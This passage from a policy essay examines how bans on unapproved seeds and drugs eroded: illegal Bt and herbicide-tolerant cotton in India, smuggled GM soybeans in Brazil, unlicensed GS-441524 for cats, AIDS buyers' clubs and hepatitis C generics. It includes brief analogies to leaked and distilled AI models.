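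The falling share exaggerates how much illegal planting declined. Between 2005 and 2007, the illegal area shrank by 40 percent, while the legal area grew almost fivefold. If the illegal area had stayed at 2 million hectares, its share would still have dropped to 24 percent. Most of the drop in share came from farmers who took up legal Bt cotton, many of whom had probably never planted the illegal kind.

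Price is one likely cause. Until 2006 the Monsanto–Mahyco joint venture was the only supplier of an approved Bt gene, and its seed cost four times as much as conventional hybrids. Andhra Pradesh took the venture to India's competition authority, won, and capped the price at 750 rupees a packet. Other states followed. Two years earlier, Gujarat's farmers had been willing to pay an average of 778 rupees for legal seed, slightly more than the cap.

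The choice of legal hybrids also widened. A list ministers gave India's Parliament shows no new approvals between April 2002 and April 2004, so for two years farmers could legally buy only Mahyco's three hybrids. Herring counts 137 approved hybrids by 2007 and 281 by 2009. More than 20 seed companies had licensed Monsanto's gene and bred it into their own cotton, including some of the best hybrids in the country. By 2006 farmers could also buy legal cotton with two Bt genes, while the Navbharat line had one.

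The timing gives some support to the price explanation. New legal hybrids began to appear in 2004, but illegal planting more than doubled the next year and first declined in 2006, the first season with capped prices. But the number of approved hybrids was rising steeply at about the same time, so national totals are not enough to separate the two causes. They probably reinforced each other, since a lower price would not persuade farmers to buy legal seed if they disliked all the approved hybrids.

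The illegal seed may also have got worse. Herring reports that K.R. Kranthi, a scientist at India's central cotton research institute, tested a limited sample of illegal brands. About 28 percent had no Bt gene, 46 percent contained a mixture, and only 26 percent were true first-generation hybrids. Popular gray-market brands attract imitators, and courts will not protect the original seller's name.

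Policing explains little of the decline. India created state and district biosafety committees from 2005, but illegal seed remained dominant in Gujarat, the state with the most of it. A survey of 200 growers there found it on 60 percent of their cotton area in 2007. Salon (2007) gives 80 percent for 2005, but that figure came from Navbharat, which had reason to advertise its success. If Gujarat grew about as much cotton in 2007 as it did in 2015, even 60 percent would be around 1.6 million hectares, more than the national table's estimate for all of India. In that case, either the survey over-represented places with a lot of illegal seed or the national estimate is too low.

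The trade eventually faded in Gujarat too. Kranthi (2015) estimated that illegal Bt cotton covered less than 50,000 of the state's 2.76 million hectares of cotton, or under 2 percent. Illegal planting later revived in India with herbicide-tolerant cotton, which the law still does not allow.

### Could the state have stopped it?

Ronald Herring, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks seeds like these escape control almost by nature. *Stealth seeds* (Herring, 2007) describes an "anarchic agrarian capitalism that defies surveillance and control", in which farmers save, cross and trade seed beyond the reach of companies and governments. In an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Center for the Advanced Study of India, he quotes a farmer in Gujarat as saying, "This is not rocket science." An Indian official told him that control was impossible on such a scale, and that officials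 who went to the fields became targets because they were trying to take away a useful technology.

Ramaswami and colleagues accept that nobody could have policed millions of cotton growers, but argue that this was unnecessary because good seed came from a much smaller number of producers and companies. State governments had wide powers to raid, inspect and seize seed supplies, and could have interrupted the supply at any stage between the seed plot and the sale.

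A rough calculation suggests that seed production was a narrow chokepoint. According to the cited fieldwork, one acre of seed plots produces 100 to 300 kilograms of seed, enough to plant about 220 to 670 acres. Supplying all 2 million hectares of illegal cotton in 2005 would have taken roughly 7,400 to 22,000 acres of seed plots, or less if many farmers used second-generation seed. These plots also need many workers at the same time of year, which makes them hard to hide from neighbours.

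Illegal seed had not spread widely in neighboring Maharashtra, which grows a great deal of cotton. Ramaswami and colleagues point out that the state had no hybrid seed industry of its own and that the Monsanto–Mahyco venture had its headquarters there. If farmers could easily have made or traded the seed themselves, the border should have mattered less.

Gujarat's politicians had good reasons to leave the trade alone. Farmers liked the seed, and local producers were well organised and had ties to politicians. At one of the producers' meetings, representatives told the researchers that they resented the occasional raids and arrests but understood that the state could not openly back an illegal business. The central government made the biosafety rules, but a state that enforced them would have had to face angry farmers. Gupta and Chandak (2005) write in *Agricultural biotechnology in India*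 that public policy "chickens out" when large-scale violations turn out to be good for business.

The state had little reason to act on safety grounds. Navbharat 151 carried the same cry1Ac gene as Mahyco's cotton, which scientists had tested extensively in India and abroad. The regulator correctly said in 2001 that nobody had studied the environmental effects of that particular hybrid, but regulators later stopped asking for new biosafety tests on hybrids with that gene. After 2002 the biosafety ban on the illegal versions mainly protected the income of Monsanto and its licensees, in effect giving Monsanto protection that Indian patent law did not.

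Ramaswami and colleagues explain the seed supply better than Herring does. Herring describes farmers breeding and swapping their own seed, which fits the second-generation trade but does not explain where millions of packets of first-generation seed came from. His later paper describes a "cottage industry" in Gujarat, which is closer to their view. But no state tried a sustained crackdown, so their claim that one would have worked is untested. A crackdown might also have pushed many farmers to second-generation seed, which they could get from any neighbour's harvest and which still outperformed conventional hybrids.

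Acting would have been easiest before the ban on Navbharat, when one company controlled the trade, its records listed its contract growers, and the crop covered 11,000 acres. The ban removed that company, but its growers kept their skills and, in some cases, the parent lines. A year or two later, authorities had many producers to find instead of one.

### Pink bollworm and the missing refuges

The March 2002 approval required farmers to plant ordinary cotton in five rows around each field or on 20 percent of the area, whichever was more. This planting, called a refuge, was meant to keep the Bt cotton effective by letting insects that the toxin would kill survive. Resistance to Cry1Ac (the protein that the cry1Ac gene produces) is usually recessive, so a caterpillar must inherit the resistant form of a gene from both parents to be resistant. If the few resistant moths mate with susceptible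 ones from the refuge, their offspring still die on Bt cotton.

Frontline predicted at the time that nobody would be able to enforce the refuge requirement, and nobody did. Ramaswami and colleagues found that almost no growers planted refuges, whether their seed was legal or illegal.

Resistance appeared first in the pink bollworm, which feeds on the seeds inside cotton bolls. Cry1Ac is less effective against it than against the American bollworm. Insects collected in Gujarat in 2008 survived 42 to 47 times the dose that killed susceptible ones, according to *Increased Frequency of Pink Bollworm Resistance to Bt Toxin Cry1Ac in China*. The next year, scientists from Monsanto and Mahyco found live caterpillars in at least a tenth of the bolls in many of the Bt fields they checked in Gujarat.

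Those scientists partly blamed the gray market. In *Field Failure of First-Generation Bt Cotton Documented with Pink Bollworm in Gujarat*, Dennehy, Head and colleagues (2011) list illegal hybrids that make less of the toxin, and the failure to plant refuges alongside them, as possible causes. This is plausible because a weak dose may spare caterpillars with only one resistant copy of the gene, which then pass it on. Resistance also appeared first in Gujarat, which had the most illegal seed and had grown it since 1998. But Monsanto and Mahyco were competing with the illegal sellers, so they had an interest in this explanation.

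Several facts count against blaming the resistance mostly on illegal seed. Gujarat's farmers also kept their cotton in the field unusually long, sometimes into spring, which let the pest breed for extra generations. By 2010 researchers had found resistance in Maharashtra too, where illegal seed was much less common, although moths from Gujarat may have helped spread it. A legal field without a refuge selects for resistant insects just as an illegal one does. ICAC (2021), an intergovernmental body for the cotton trade, called resistance in India "inevitable" because farmers planted expensive Bt hybrids almost everywhere and refuges were "a mirage".

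China's experience suggests that second-generation seed can even help counter resistance. Chinese farmers began planting much more of it after 2010 because it was cheap, and the quarter of plants that lacked the Bt gene acted as a refuge scattered through each field. Fabrick and colleagues report that pink bollworms there had begun to develop resistance but became susceptible again. In the United States, most Arizona growers planted the required refuges, and a campaign that combined Bt cotton with releases of sterile moths later eradicated the pest from the country's cotton areas.

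Illegal planting may therefore have brought forward the first failures in Gujarat, by spreading Bt cotton early and sometimes in a weak form, but it can hardly explain the later losses. By 2015 pink bollworms were surviving on the newer cotton with two Bt genes, and Kranthi estimated that Gujarat had lost 7 to 8 percent of its crop to them that year. Illegal seed is not among the twelve causes he lists, which include long growing seasons, missing refuges and the Indian practice of growing Bt cotton as hybrids, whose bolls contain some seeds without the toxins.

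## When illegal planting becomes normal: herbicide-tolerant cotton in India and smuggled soybeans in Brazil

Officials in Gujarat knew about the illegal Bt cotton of the early 2000s and had the legal power to raid its seed producers, but they mostly left the trade alone. This is an example of tolerated violation, in which many people break a rule fairly openly and authorities who know about it and could act choose to do little. Sometimes legalisation after the fact follows, when the government changes the law to permit what people are already doing.

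Enforcement fails when the state makes a serious effort and still cannot stop the trade. This is easy to confuse with a state that never tried, because in both cases the statistics show a ban alongside a lot of illegal planting. If a trade survives years of determined raids, the good is probably hard to control, but a trade that nobody tried to stop is mainly evidence about politics.

Herring cites both India's cotton and Brazil's smuggled soybeans as examples of seed that escapes state control. Brazil fits that view only partly, because politicians called off the most serious attempt at enforcement within months.

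### Soybeans from across the border

Monsanto's Roundup Ready soybeans carry a gene that lets them survive glyphosate, so a farmer can spray a growing field and kill only the weeds. Argentina approved them in 1996, and by 2001 they made up about 90 percent of its soybean crop (Schnepf 2003, *Genetically Engineered Soybeans*). Monsanto had no patent there, and farmers freely saved and resold the seed. Soybeans pollinate themselves, so saved seed grows into much the same plant as its parent. They therefore lacked the protection against copying that hybrid cotton had in Gujarat.

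Brazil's biosafety commission, CTNBio, approved the same soybeans in September 1998. Greenpeace and a consumer group sued, and the courts suspended the approval before anyone had planted legally, ruling that the law required an environmental impact study, which nobody had done. By then farmers in Rio Grande do Sul, the southernmost state, were already growing seed from Argentina. "Bags of it just fall from trucks and people plant it," one farmer joked in a 1999 press report that IATP, an American farm policy institute, republished.

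The state government tried to stop them. A governor from the Workers' Party won the 1998 election and promised a state free of genetically modified (GM) crops. Late in 1999, according to *The paradoxes of resistance in Brazil* (Bauer, 2006), officials ran 700 tests on grain silos, confiscated 3,588 sacks of GM soybeans and referred 24 producers to the federal police. The sacks held about 215 tonnes, enough to sow roughly 2,900 hectares at the seeding rate Schnepf uses. Three years later, according to Dawn's *Brazil farmers make first legal GM soya planting*, practically all of the 66,000 hectares of soybeans in one district of the state were GM.

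Farmers blocked roads and refused to cooperate with officials. The state government offered a three-week pause so that they could replant with conventional seed, with the state bank covering the cost, but the main farmers' federation walked out of the talks. On December 8, 1999, the state parliament stopped all enforcement on the grounds that GM crops were a federal matter. The state government regained its enforcement powers only in November 2000, and voters gave politicians little reason to use them. In a 1999 poll, 72 percent of respondents said they would not buy GM food, but only 35 percent wanted to prosecute the farmers who grew it.

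Federal law made unauthorised planting a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. GMWatch's *Brazil police sampling crops for illicit GM soy* (2003) reports that in early 2003 a police investigator in the state was working on just 20 cases, and that courts often reduced first offenders' sentences to a fine and community service.

Nobody kept official statistics on the illegal crop, and estimates varied widely. The outgoing agriculture secretary put the GM share of the state's soybeans at 15 percent in late 1998. A year later, a seed producer said 30 percent, while the new secretary, using test kits, found 4 percent. By 2003 the usual estimate was 80 percent. For Brazil as a whole, Schnepf gives estimates of 10 to 30 percent.

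The ban therefore collapsed in one state and held fairly well in most of the others. Bauer attributes the compliance to foreign demand, because buyers in Europe and Japan wanted conventional soybeans and some paid extra for them. Bauer also notes that Paraná, a large producer further north, destroyed smuggled seed. Silva (2005), in *Annual Agricultural Biotechnology Report*, attributes it to biology, because Argentine seed grew well in southern Brazil but breeders had not yet developed varieties for the warmer and wetter regions. Both explanations are plausible, though Schnepf saw no premium large enough to offset the savings from GM seed. After legalisation, the GM share of the national soybean area rose to about 66 percent by 2007, so the ban had delayed GM planting on much of Brazil's farmland by several years.

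### Legalising a crop already in the ground

China, the largest importer of soybeans, announced in 2001 that it would accept GM soybeans only if the exporting country had approved them. In January 2003 it rejected Brazil's first application, partly because Brazil did not officially recognise that it grew GM soybeans. President Lula's new government could not certify the harvest then coming in, and could not easily destroy it. Schnepf reports that the agriculture minister, who favoured legalisation, and the environment minister, who opposed it, agreed that strict enforcement would mean burning every GM crop and imprisoning growers for one to three years.

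In March 2003 the government issued a temporary measure that allowed farmers to sell that year's harvest, and expected them to obey the ban afterwards. But the courts had still not settled the case when the next planting season approached, and on September 25 a second measure let farmers plant whatever GM seed they already had. José Alencar, the acting president, hesitated for three days before signing, and acknowledged that the measure "contradicts Brazilian legislation", according to GMWatch's *GM soya illegal but government approved fertile ground for crisis*. Farmers who wanted to sell GM soybeans had to promise not to buy seed of untraced origin again, although the measure did not provide for any legal sale of GM seed to them.

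A third exemption covered the 2004–05 crop. *Contracting under Weak Institutions* (Zylbersztajn and Machado Filho, 2006) says these temporary laws "allowed the farmers to do what they had already done". In March 2005 Congress passed the Biosafety Law, which confirmed CTNBio's authority to approve GM crops and to decide whether they needed an environmental study.

Farmers may have concluded that the government would forgive the next violation too. In 2005, traders expected illegal GM cotton to cover as much as 30 percent of Brazil's cotton area, according to Silva. That December, Osava (2005) reported in *BRAZIL* that a company in Rio Grande do Sul had been accused of selling smuggled GM maize. But both crops offered savings of their own, so some farmers would probably have smuggled them even if the government had enforced its ban on GM soybeans.

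### Royalties at the grain mill

Brazilian law gave Monsanto a claim to royalties on its gene, but the company had no practical way to enforce it while the crop was illegal. Even after legalisation, Monsanto could not add a fee to the price of seed, as it did in the United States, because farmers had saved their seed or bought it from smugglers. Suing farmers one by one would have been slow and expensive.

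Monsanto collected royalties on the harvest instead. Under its agreements with farmers' groups, seed producers and soybean crushers, farmers declared on delivery whether their beans were GM. *The institutional and legal environment for GM soy in Brazil* (Franke, Greco and colleagues, 2009) describes the terms. A farmer who had bought licensed seed could deliver a set amount of grain without a further charge. A farmer who declared GM beans from other seed paid 2 percent of the crop. If a farmer declared conventional beans, the buyer could check them on the spot with a test strip. If more than 5 percent of the delivery was GM, the farmer paid 3 percent plus the cost of the test.

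These penalties are surprisingly mild. A farmer who declares his GM beans pays 2 percent of his crop, while one who hides them pays 3 percent if the buyer tests the delivery. If we ignore the cost of the test, hiding them is cheaper on average unless buyers test at least two thirds of the deliveries that farmers call conventional, so the scheme could work only with testing at that rate.

Buyers had a reason to do so. *Private governance in royalty collection* (Mendez del Villar, Ferreira and colleagues, 2007) found that the scheme had led to systematic testing at the warehouse, and that grain collectors kept 15 percent of the royalties. At the prices Silva gives for the 2005–06 season, the royalty was about $4.20 a tonne for declared beans and $6.30 for undeclared ones. Collectors would have kept 63 cents a tonne on declared beans and, if the same percentage applied, 95 cents on undeclared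 ones.

The low rate also helped. Schnepf estimates that American farmers paid about twice as much, the equivalent of $8 to $9 a tonne. Farmers also had few mills to sell to, so they had little chance of finding a buyer outside the scheme, although Franke and colleagues knew of no objective study of how many evaded it. Monsanto had no patent on the gene in Argentina. It sought a similar agreement there without success and decided not to sell its next GM soybean in the country.

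Nobody could practically control the millions of hectares planted with smuggled and saved seed, but nearly all the grain still had to pass through a small number of mills. Monsanto could therefore collect money at the mills, which was enough for the company, but this did not limit who grew the crop and would not have satisfied Greenpeace. AI has no obvious equivalent of the mill, because someone who runs a leaked model can use most of its answers without passing them through anyone else.

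The people who control a chokepoint can also bargain over the terms for policing it. By October 2014, 500 companies had agreed to police royalties on Monsanto's newer soybeans at more than 3,000 delivery points, according to Reuters' *Royalty debate rages on in Brazil over GM crops* (2014), but some exporters had not agreed. Global AgInvesting's *Brazil Big Soy Exporters Await Payment Offer From Monsanto* reports that members of one trade association, which bought 85 percent of Brazil's soybeans, were still waiting for Monsanto to say what it would pay them.

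### Herbicide-tolerant cotton in India

India has had legal Bt cotton since 2002 but has never approved herbicide-tolerant cotton. The Mahyco–Monsanto venture applied in 2015 to sell cotton with both traits, but withdrew in 2016 after field trials, objecting to government policies on sharing technology. Down To Earth reports that Bayer, which had bought Monsanto, resubmitted the application in 2021. The chairman of a seed industry federation says Mahyco applied in 2024, which may refer to a later filing. *India a complex market for GM crops with Govt indecisive, say analysts* (2026) reports that the government had still not decided as of December 3, 2026.

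Illegal seed spread during the wait. An official of the National Seed Association of India estimated that sales rose from 3 million packets in 2020 to at least 7.5 million in 2021. *India fails to weed out illegal herbicide-tolerant cotton* (2021) also quotes dealers who said the seed had been on sale in Maharashtra and Telangana for more than a decade.

The latest figures come from the study that found unapproved herbicide-tolerant cotton on 24 to 30 percent of India's cotton area in 2025–26, or 6.5 to 7.2 million acres. The South Asia Biotechnology Centre, which released it in October 2026, surveyed farmers, traced supply chains and tested plants in 16 districts of four states. Business Standard's *Govt should allow HTBt cotton cultivation; farmers need tech* (2026) gives annual sales of 12.5 million illegal packets worth about 15 billion rupees (Rs 1,500 crore), out of 55 million packets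 of cotton seed sold in all. Jha reports adoption by state:

| State | Adoption of unapproved herbicide-tolerant cotton | Highest district reported |
|---|---|---|
| Telangana | 66% | Mahabubabad, 82% |
| Maharashtra | 58% | Yavatmal, 76% |
| Andhra Pradesh | 49% | Kurnool, 75% |
| Rajasthan | little | – |

Nearly 42 percent of the samples contained four added genes, including Vip3A, an insect-resistance gene that India has never approved. The centre also found at least one GM trait in 98.2 percent of samples, but that figure includes approved Bt cotton, so it does not measure illegal planting. Sales of the main approved seed fell by 22.3 percent between 2022 and 2026.

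The two seed industry bodies that supported the study have reason to favour a high estimate, because they want the government to approve herbicide-tolerant cotton and their members lose sales to illegal seed. The national figure also depends on assumptions about places the centre did not survey, including Gujarat, the source of much of the illegal seed sold in Madhya Pradesh. Still, Down To Earth's survey there, which had no link to the industry study, also found the seed in wide use. The trade is plainly large, though the exact share is uncertain.

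Farmers buy the seed mainly to save labour. According to the centre, weeding by hand costs 12,000 to 15,000 rupees an acre, while spraying glyphosate costs 750 to 850. In the villages that Down To Earth visited, an illegal packet cost 500 to 1,200 rupees more than an approved one. A farmer who sows two packets an acre therefore pays at most 2,400 rupees extra to save more than 11,000. A price cap probably helped to shrink Gujarat's gray market, but one would do little here because no legal seed tolerates glyphosate.

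Enforcement has been light, and it looks much more as if officials tolerated the illegal planting than tried and failed to stop it. Down To Earth mentions a seizure of just over 700 packets in Maharashtra in 2025. A central government committee investigated the planting in 2018, but the government never published the committee's report. In 2021, the regulator's member secretary declined to comment officially because state governments were responsible for enforcement. Vijay Jawandhiya, a farmers' leader who had written to several of those governments, complained that none of them wanted to know where the seed came from.

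### Why only one of the bans ended

Brazil's illegal soybeans had to pass a check at a foreign border. Once China demanded proof of approval, Brazil's government could no longer ignore the crop without risking exports, and it acted within about ten weeks of China's refusal. The timing doesn't prove that the refusal was the cause, though, because Lula's government, with an agriculture minister who favoured GM crops, took office in the same month as the refusal. Indian cotton farmers have faced no such border check. Mills in Madhya Pradesh liked the fibre from one of the illegal varieties, and farmers could sell it like any other cotton.

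Brazil also had less left to decide. CTNBio had approved the soybeans in 1998, and the dispute was whether it had the authority to approve them without an environmental study, which Congress could settle by passing a law. In India, the applicant itself withdrew for five years. When members of parliament asked about the delay in 2025, the Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare's *HTBT. Seeds* (2025) answered only that two cases on GM crops were before the Supreme Court. Those cases date from 2004 and 2005, and the regulator approved dozens of Bt cotton hybrids in the next few years, so the litigation cannot fully explain the delay.

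Farmers' politics also differed. By 2003 most soybean growers in Rio Grande do Sul were breaking the law, and a powerful federation spoke for them, whereas Indian farmers' groups disagree with one another. Shetkari Sanghatana, based in Maharashtra, campaigns for legalisation, while the Bharatiya Kisan Sangh, a large farmers' union, wants the government to withdraw even approved Bt cotton, according to Organiser's *Bharatiya Kisan Sangh demands centre to de-notify BT Cotton* (2026). A minister would anger one side by approving the new seed and the other by cracking down on it. Doing nothing is politically safer, because farmers who want the seed can already get it.

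Export pressure seems to be the most important of these differences, because it made tolerating illegal planting a problem for the government itself. If so, widespread violation does not lead to legalisation on its own, and it can last for many years when nobody in power needs it to end.

### What nobody checked in the meantime

Zylbersztajn and Machado Filho point out that farmers who buy certified seed can sue if it fails. Buyers of illegal seed give up that right. In Madhya Pradesh, a farmer who had bought packets of Glypho Guard 4G told Down To Earth that the distributor named on them might not even exist. Others had no seller to claim against when they found that the variety called Killer yielded less by weight than ordinary Bt cotton, and many went back to approved seed. In Rio Grande do Sul, where Argentine seed displaced varieties bred for the local climate, farmers who compared the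 two during the 2004 drought reported that the GM crop yielded 6 percent less.

The court order that suspended Brazil's approval of GM soybeans also suspended the safety monitoring attached to it. In 1998 CTNBio had required Monsanto to track weeds, soil organisms and any spread of the gene to other plants, and to report every year. Farmers went on planting GM soybeans on a large scale without the studies that either the regulator or the court had wanted.

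In India glyphosate is legal only on tea plantations and land without crops, so cotton farmers who spray it are breaking a second rule and have no approved instructions. National glyphosate use rose from 27.7 million litres to 35.6 million in a year. C.D. Mayee, president of the South Asia Biotechnology Centre, argues that farmers can manage the risk of resistant weeds and insects properly only once the seed is legal. He is probably too optimistic, since hardly any growers in Gujarat planted refuges even with legal Bt cotton. But approval would give regulators a named company to hold responsible for monitoring. No company has that duty for the Vip3A gene now. If insects adapt to it in illegal fields, any approved seed that later relies on it will protect farmers less from its first season.

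## Unapproved drugs made from published knowledge

A chemist can often copy a drug without a sample, because patents and journal articles describe the molecule and a competent laboratory can work out from them how to make it. Illegal cotton breeders in Gujarat, by contrast, needed parent plants, and Brazilian farmers needed soybeans that someone had carried over the border. Finding the right molecule and showing that it works is the expensive part of developing a drug, and the copier skips both. A company that distils a rival's AI model similarly skips much of the cost of developing one.

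A drug's public formula does not guarantee a supply, because someone still has to get the ingredients and run a factory. The sedative methaqualone largely disappeared from the United States in the 1980s even though any chemist could look up its structure.

Published trials also change what an illegal copy is worth to a buyer. In the model of one buyer and one seller, q was the chance that the illegal version works. For a copied drug, q is the product of two chances:

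q = m × r

Here m is the chance that the molecule does what the buyer wants, and r is the chance that the vial contains that molecule in a usable dose. A successful trial raises m for everyone, including people who will buy from an unlicensed maker, but it gives them no information about r. Suppose r is 0.8 and a trial raises m from 0.2 to 0.9. Then q, the product of m and r, rises from 0.16 to 0.72, and the illegal vial is worth four and a half times as much, even though the maker has done nothing to improve it.

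### A cat drug without a licence

Feline infectious peritonitis (FIP) develops when a common cat coronavirus mutates. It kills an estimated 0.3 to 1.4 percent of the world's cats each year, and until recently almost no cat survived it. In a 2018 study, a compound called GS-441524 worked very well in ten laboratory cats. A year later the same researchers reported from a trial of 31 pet cats that it could reverse the disease. The American drug company Gilead holds the patent on GS-441524, a simpler relative of its human antiviral remdesivir.

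Gilead stopped developing the drug for cats, possibly to keep studying the compound against human viruses, according to *Unlicensed GS-441524-Like Antiviral Therapy Can Be Effective for at-Home Treatment* (Jones, Novicoff and colleagues, 2021). Cat owners now knew the drug, the dose (4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, injected daily for 12 weeks) and the likely result, but they could not buy it legally, so unlicensed manufacturers sold it over the internet. The makers of the best-known brand, Mutian, marketed it as a dietary supplement and left GS-441524 off the label.

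The first buyers reportedly paid $10,000 to $20,000 for a course of treatment. By 2020 the average was $4,920, and Jones and colleagues suspect that competition among makers brought the price down. Most owners gave the injections themselves. Only 8.7 percent had significant help from a vet in giving the drug, partly because some vets feared for their licences.

Jones and colleagues surveyed members of FIP Warriors, a large Facebook group, between July and October 2020. Of the 393 cats in their analysis, 380 (96.7 percent) were alive. Owners described 54 percent of the cats as cured, and most of the others were in the 12-week observation period after treatment. About one cat in eight had relapsed.

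The survival figure is almost certainly too high, as Jones and colleagues say. They recruited owners from a support group and counted only cats that had finished 12 weeks of treatment or had died. Owners whose cats had died had little reason to stay in the group, let alone spend half an hour on a survey about it.

Two later sets of data are less exposed to this problem. *Prospective Analysis of Clinicopathologic Correlates of At-Home Feline Infectious Peritonitis Treatment* (2025) followed owners recruited in 2022, when their cats were diagnosed or began treatment, and found a success rate of about 83 percent. *Unlicensed antiviral treatment with GS‐441524*, by Schlachet, Schuller and Carranza Valencia, used a Facebook group's records of 344 cats in western Switzerland. It counted 251 cured, 58 dead and 35 still in treatment, a cure rate of 81 percent among cats with a known outcome. At the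 corresponding death rate of 19 percent, about 74 of the 393 cats in the 2020 survey would have died, but the owners reported only 13 deaths.

Some of these cats may never have had FIP, since vets can rarely confirm it in a living animal without surgery. But even a cure rate of about 80 percent is remarkable for a disease that used to kill nearly every cat that developed it. It also implies that most of the vials contained a working drug.

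Chemical tests support this, but they also show that the makers controlled the dose loosely. *Development and Physicochemical Stability of an Oral GS‐441524 Suspension* (2026) summarises tests by Kent and colleagues of 87 injectable products from the black market. About 95 percent contained more GS-441524 than the label stated, by an average of 39 percent. Of 40 tablets and capsules, 58 percent contained less than the label stated, also by an average of 39 percent, and most of the rest contained far more.

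These errors matter because the group's administrators often moved cats from injections to capsules after two to four weeks. A cat switched from a typical injection to one of the weak capsules at the same labelled dose would get less than half as much drug. Jones and colleagues had noticed that owners used higher doses than the published trials, with an average starting dose of 6.7 milligrams per kilogram, and wondered whether the unlicensed products were weak. The later tests suggest that most of the injections were stronger than labelled, so many cats received even more drug than their owners thought.

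In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said it did not intend to act against vets who prescribed GS-441524 made to order by a pharmacy, and a legal prescription product went on sale that June. The effect on the unofficial market is unclear, because the studies of home treatment cover cats treated before then. The model predicts that American buyers would switch if the legal price were close to the unofficial one, since they would gain a known dose and a vet's help. Unlicensed makers still had customers in other countries. Switzerland had no approved product as late as June 2026, although its pharmacists may prepare the drug themselves.

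### AIDS buyers' clubs

Thousands of American AIDS patients went to Mexico in the 1980s for ribavirin and isoprinosine, two drugs that might have had some value against the disease, according to a paper from the Cato Institute. Federal law prohibited them from bringing unapproved drugs home, but the FDA already let people carry in small amounts for personal use.

In 1988 the FDA's commissioner announced this practice as policy. According to *New Rules for New Drugs* (Edgar and Rothman, 1990), patients with any disease could import up to three months' supply of an unapproved drug for their own use, in person or by mail, if they named an American doctor who would supervise the treatment.

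The FDA had been much stricter about laetrile, an unproven cancer remedy that groups of patients brought in from Mexico in the 1970s. It kept laetrile out, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 1979 that the agency could withhold it even from dying patients. Edgar and Rothman give two reasons for the change. Most cancer patients had other plausible treatments, while AIDS patients had only a handful of approved drugs. The government also could not stop determined activists from flying abroad and bringing back drugs that were legal there.

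The FDA's policy excused patients who imported unapproved drugs but did not legalize the trade. The agency blocked a Canadian company's plan to cut its price for dextran sulfate, another drug that people hoped would treat AIDS, and make it easier for Americans to order by mail, because it considered the plan commercial promotion. In March 1989, a network of overseas doctors and suppliers prepared to import drugs for American patients after consulting lawyers who knew the FDA's guidelines. An FDA spokesman replied that the policy was "for individuals, not organizations," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Network Set to Import AIDS Drugs That Are Not Approved by FDA*.

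Buyers' clubs, however, were organisations. They grew out of the AIDS activist movement and sold experimental drugs, as well as approved medicines at well below the usual price. *Unequal Treatments*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, called them "clearly illegal" and complained that the FDA avoided questions about their legal status. The clubs were a tolerated violation, like the cotton trade in Gujarat, but the FDA had also published a rule that came close to permitting them.

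#### New rules for approval

The FDA was loosening its approval process at the same time. Drug trials normally run in three phases, which test first for safety, then for signs that the drug works, and finally for both in a large group of patients. In May 1987 the FDA began to let companies sell some drugs for serious diseases before the trials were over. For immediately life-threatening diseases, the commissioner could refuse only if the evidence gave no reasonable basis for thinking that the drug "may be effective" or showed that it was unreasonably dangerous.

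In October 1988 the FDA offered to help companies design faster trials of drugs for life-threatening or severely debilitating diseases. Edgar and Rothman thought this could in effect eliminate the third phase of trials, and that data from perhaps 200 patients might be enough to get a drug on sale. Congress also passed a law that year requiring the government to test any underground AIDS drugs patients were using.

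The clubs deserve only part of the credit. Edgar and Rothman write that AIDS activists achieved what earlier critics of the FDA could not, but drug companies and the Reagan administration had wanted looser rules for years. Activists also staged protests, such as lying down outside the FDA's headquarters with painted tombstones. Illegal imports added a practical limit on the FDA's power, since patients could sometimes get a drug that it refused to approve.

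A comparison in Reason supports a political explanation. In one week of July 1991, one FDA committee recommended approving the AIDS drug ddI, which officials blamed for at least six deaths, while another recommended keeping the Alzheimer's drug THA off the market. AIDS activists marched outside the FDA that week, but nobody marched for Alzheimer's patients. However, two drugs are a very small sample, and the committees may have had better evidence for ddI.

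The looser rules and the imports both made it harder to find out which drugs worked. A patient who can buy a drug has less reason to join a trial in which he may get a placebo. If patients in a trial secretly take other drugs, the researchers need a larger group to separate the effects. Edgar and Rothman worried that rich patients would buy early access while poor ones filled the trials.

### Generic drugs for hepatitis C

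For hepatitis C, both m and r were high and the obstacle was price. New antivirals that cure most patients arrived in 2013, but were so expensive that Britain's National Health Service gave them only to some people and told others to wait. *The Lived Experience of Inequalities in the Provision of Treatment* describes this from a patient's point of view. Indian factories were making generic versions for a small fraction of the price.

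Buyers' clubs connected patients with sellers in India. In Britain, people may import up to three months of medicine for personal use, so the patient was the legal importer and the club acted as the patient's agent. Patients in Australia, Italy and Switzerland had similar rights. The seller was also obeying Indian law. FixHepC, an Australian club, supplied a 12-week course of two generics, sofosbuvir and daclatasvir, for $1,000 to patients with a prescription, according to *Pathways to ensure universal and affordable access to hepatitis C treatment*.

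The generics worked about as well as the branded drugs. *Effectiveness of generic direct-acting agents for the treatment of hepatitis C* pools 18 studies of 57,249 patients and reports a cure rate of 98 percent among those who followed the treatment plan. In the eight studies that also counted patients who dropped out or strayed from the plan, the overall cure rate was 96 percent. In the four studies that compared generic and branded drugs directly, patients were equally likely to be cured with either, give or take about 2 percent.

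That review covers generics in general and is mainly evidence about the factories. *Pathways* reports that patients in Australia who imported the drugs themselves had cure rates similar to those of branded treatment. The generic did worse in one small comparison, *Comparative Antiviral Efficacy of Generic Sofosbuvir versus Brand Name Sofosbuvir with Ribavirin*, where it cured 21 of 25 patients and the branded drug cured 28 of 31. The gap could easily be due to chance, although groups this small could also hide a real difference.

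The drugs were of high quality because supplying them was barely illegal anywhere. Lawful manufacturers made them for a large lawful market, so the clubs' customers got drugs that had been through ordinary quality control. But the scheme's reach was limited, because doctors in some countries could not prescribe an unlicensed drug, and a patient needed $1,000, a prescription and enough confidence to order medicine from abroad. *Pathways* calls personal import an ad hoc measure that cannot replace a public programme.

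### Retatrutide in late 2026

Retatrutide, a drug the American company Eli Lilly is developing, imitates three hormones that affect appetite and metabolism. One of them is GLP-1, which the approved weight-loss drug semaglutide also imitates. People in Lilly's trials lost up to 30 percent of their body weight. The results were widely reported and raised demand long before anyone could legally buy the drug.

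As of November 2026, no country had approved it. Lilly planned to apply to the FDA in the first quarter of 2027. The FDA says American pharmacies may not compound it (make it to order), although they do this with GS-441524 for cats.

#### How many people use it

Nobody has a good estimate of the number of users. A research letter published in October found 13,589 people on Reddit who said they were currently taking retatrutide (Stransky, 2026, *How Plans, Clinicians Should Handle Gray-Market Retatrutide*). This is probably an undercount, because most users of any drug never post about it, although some who posted may have been taking something else.

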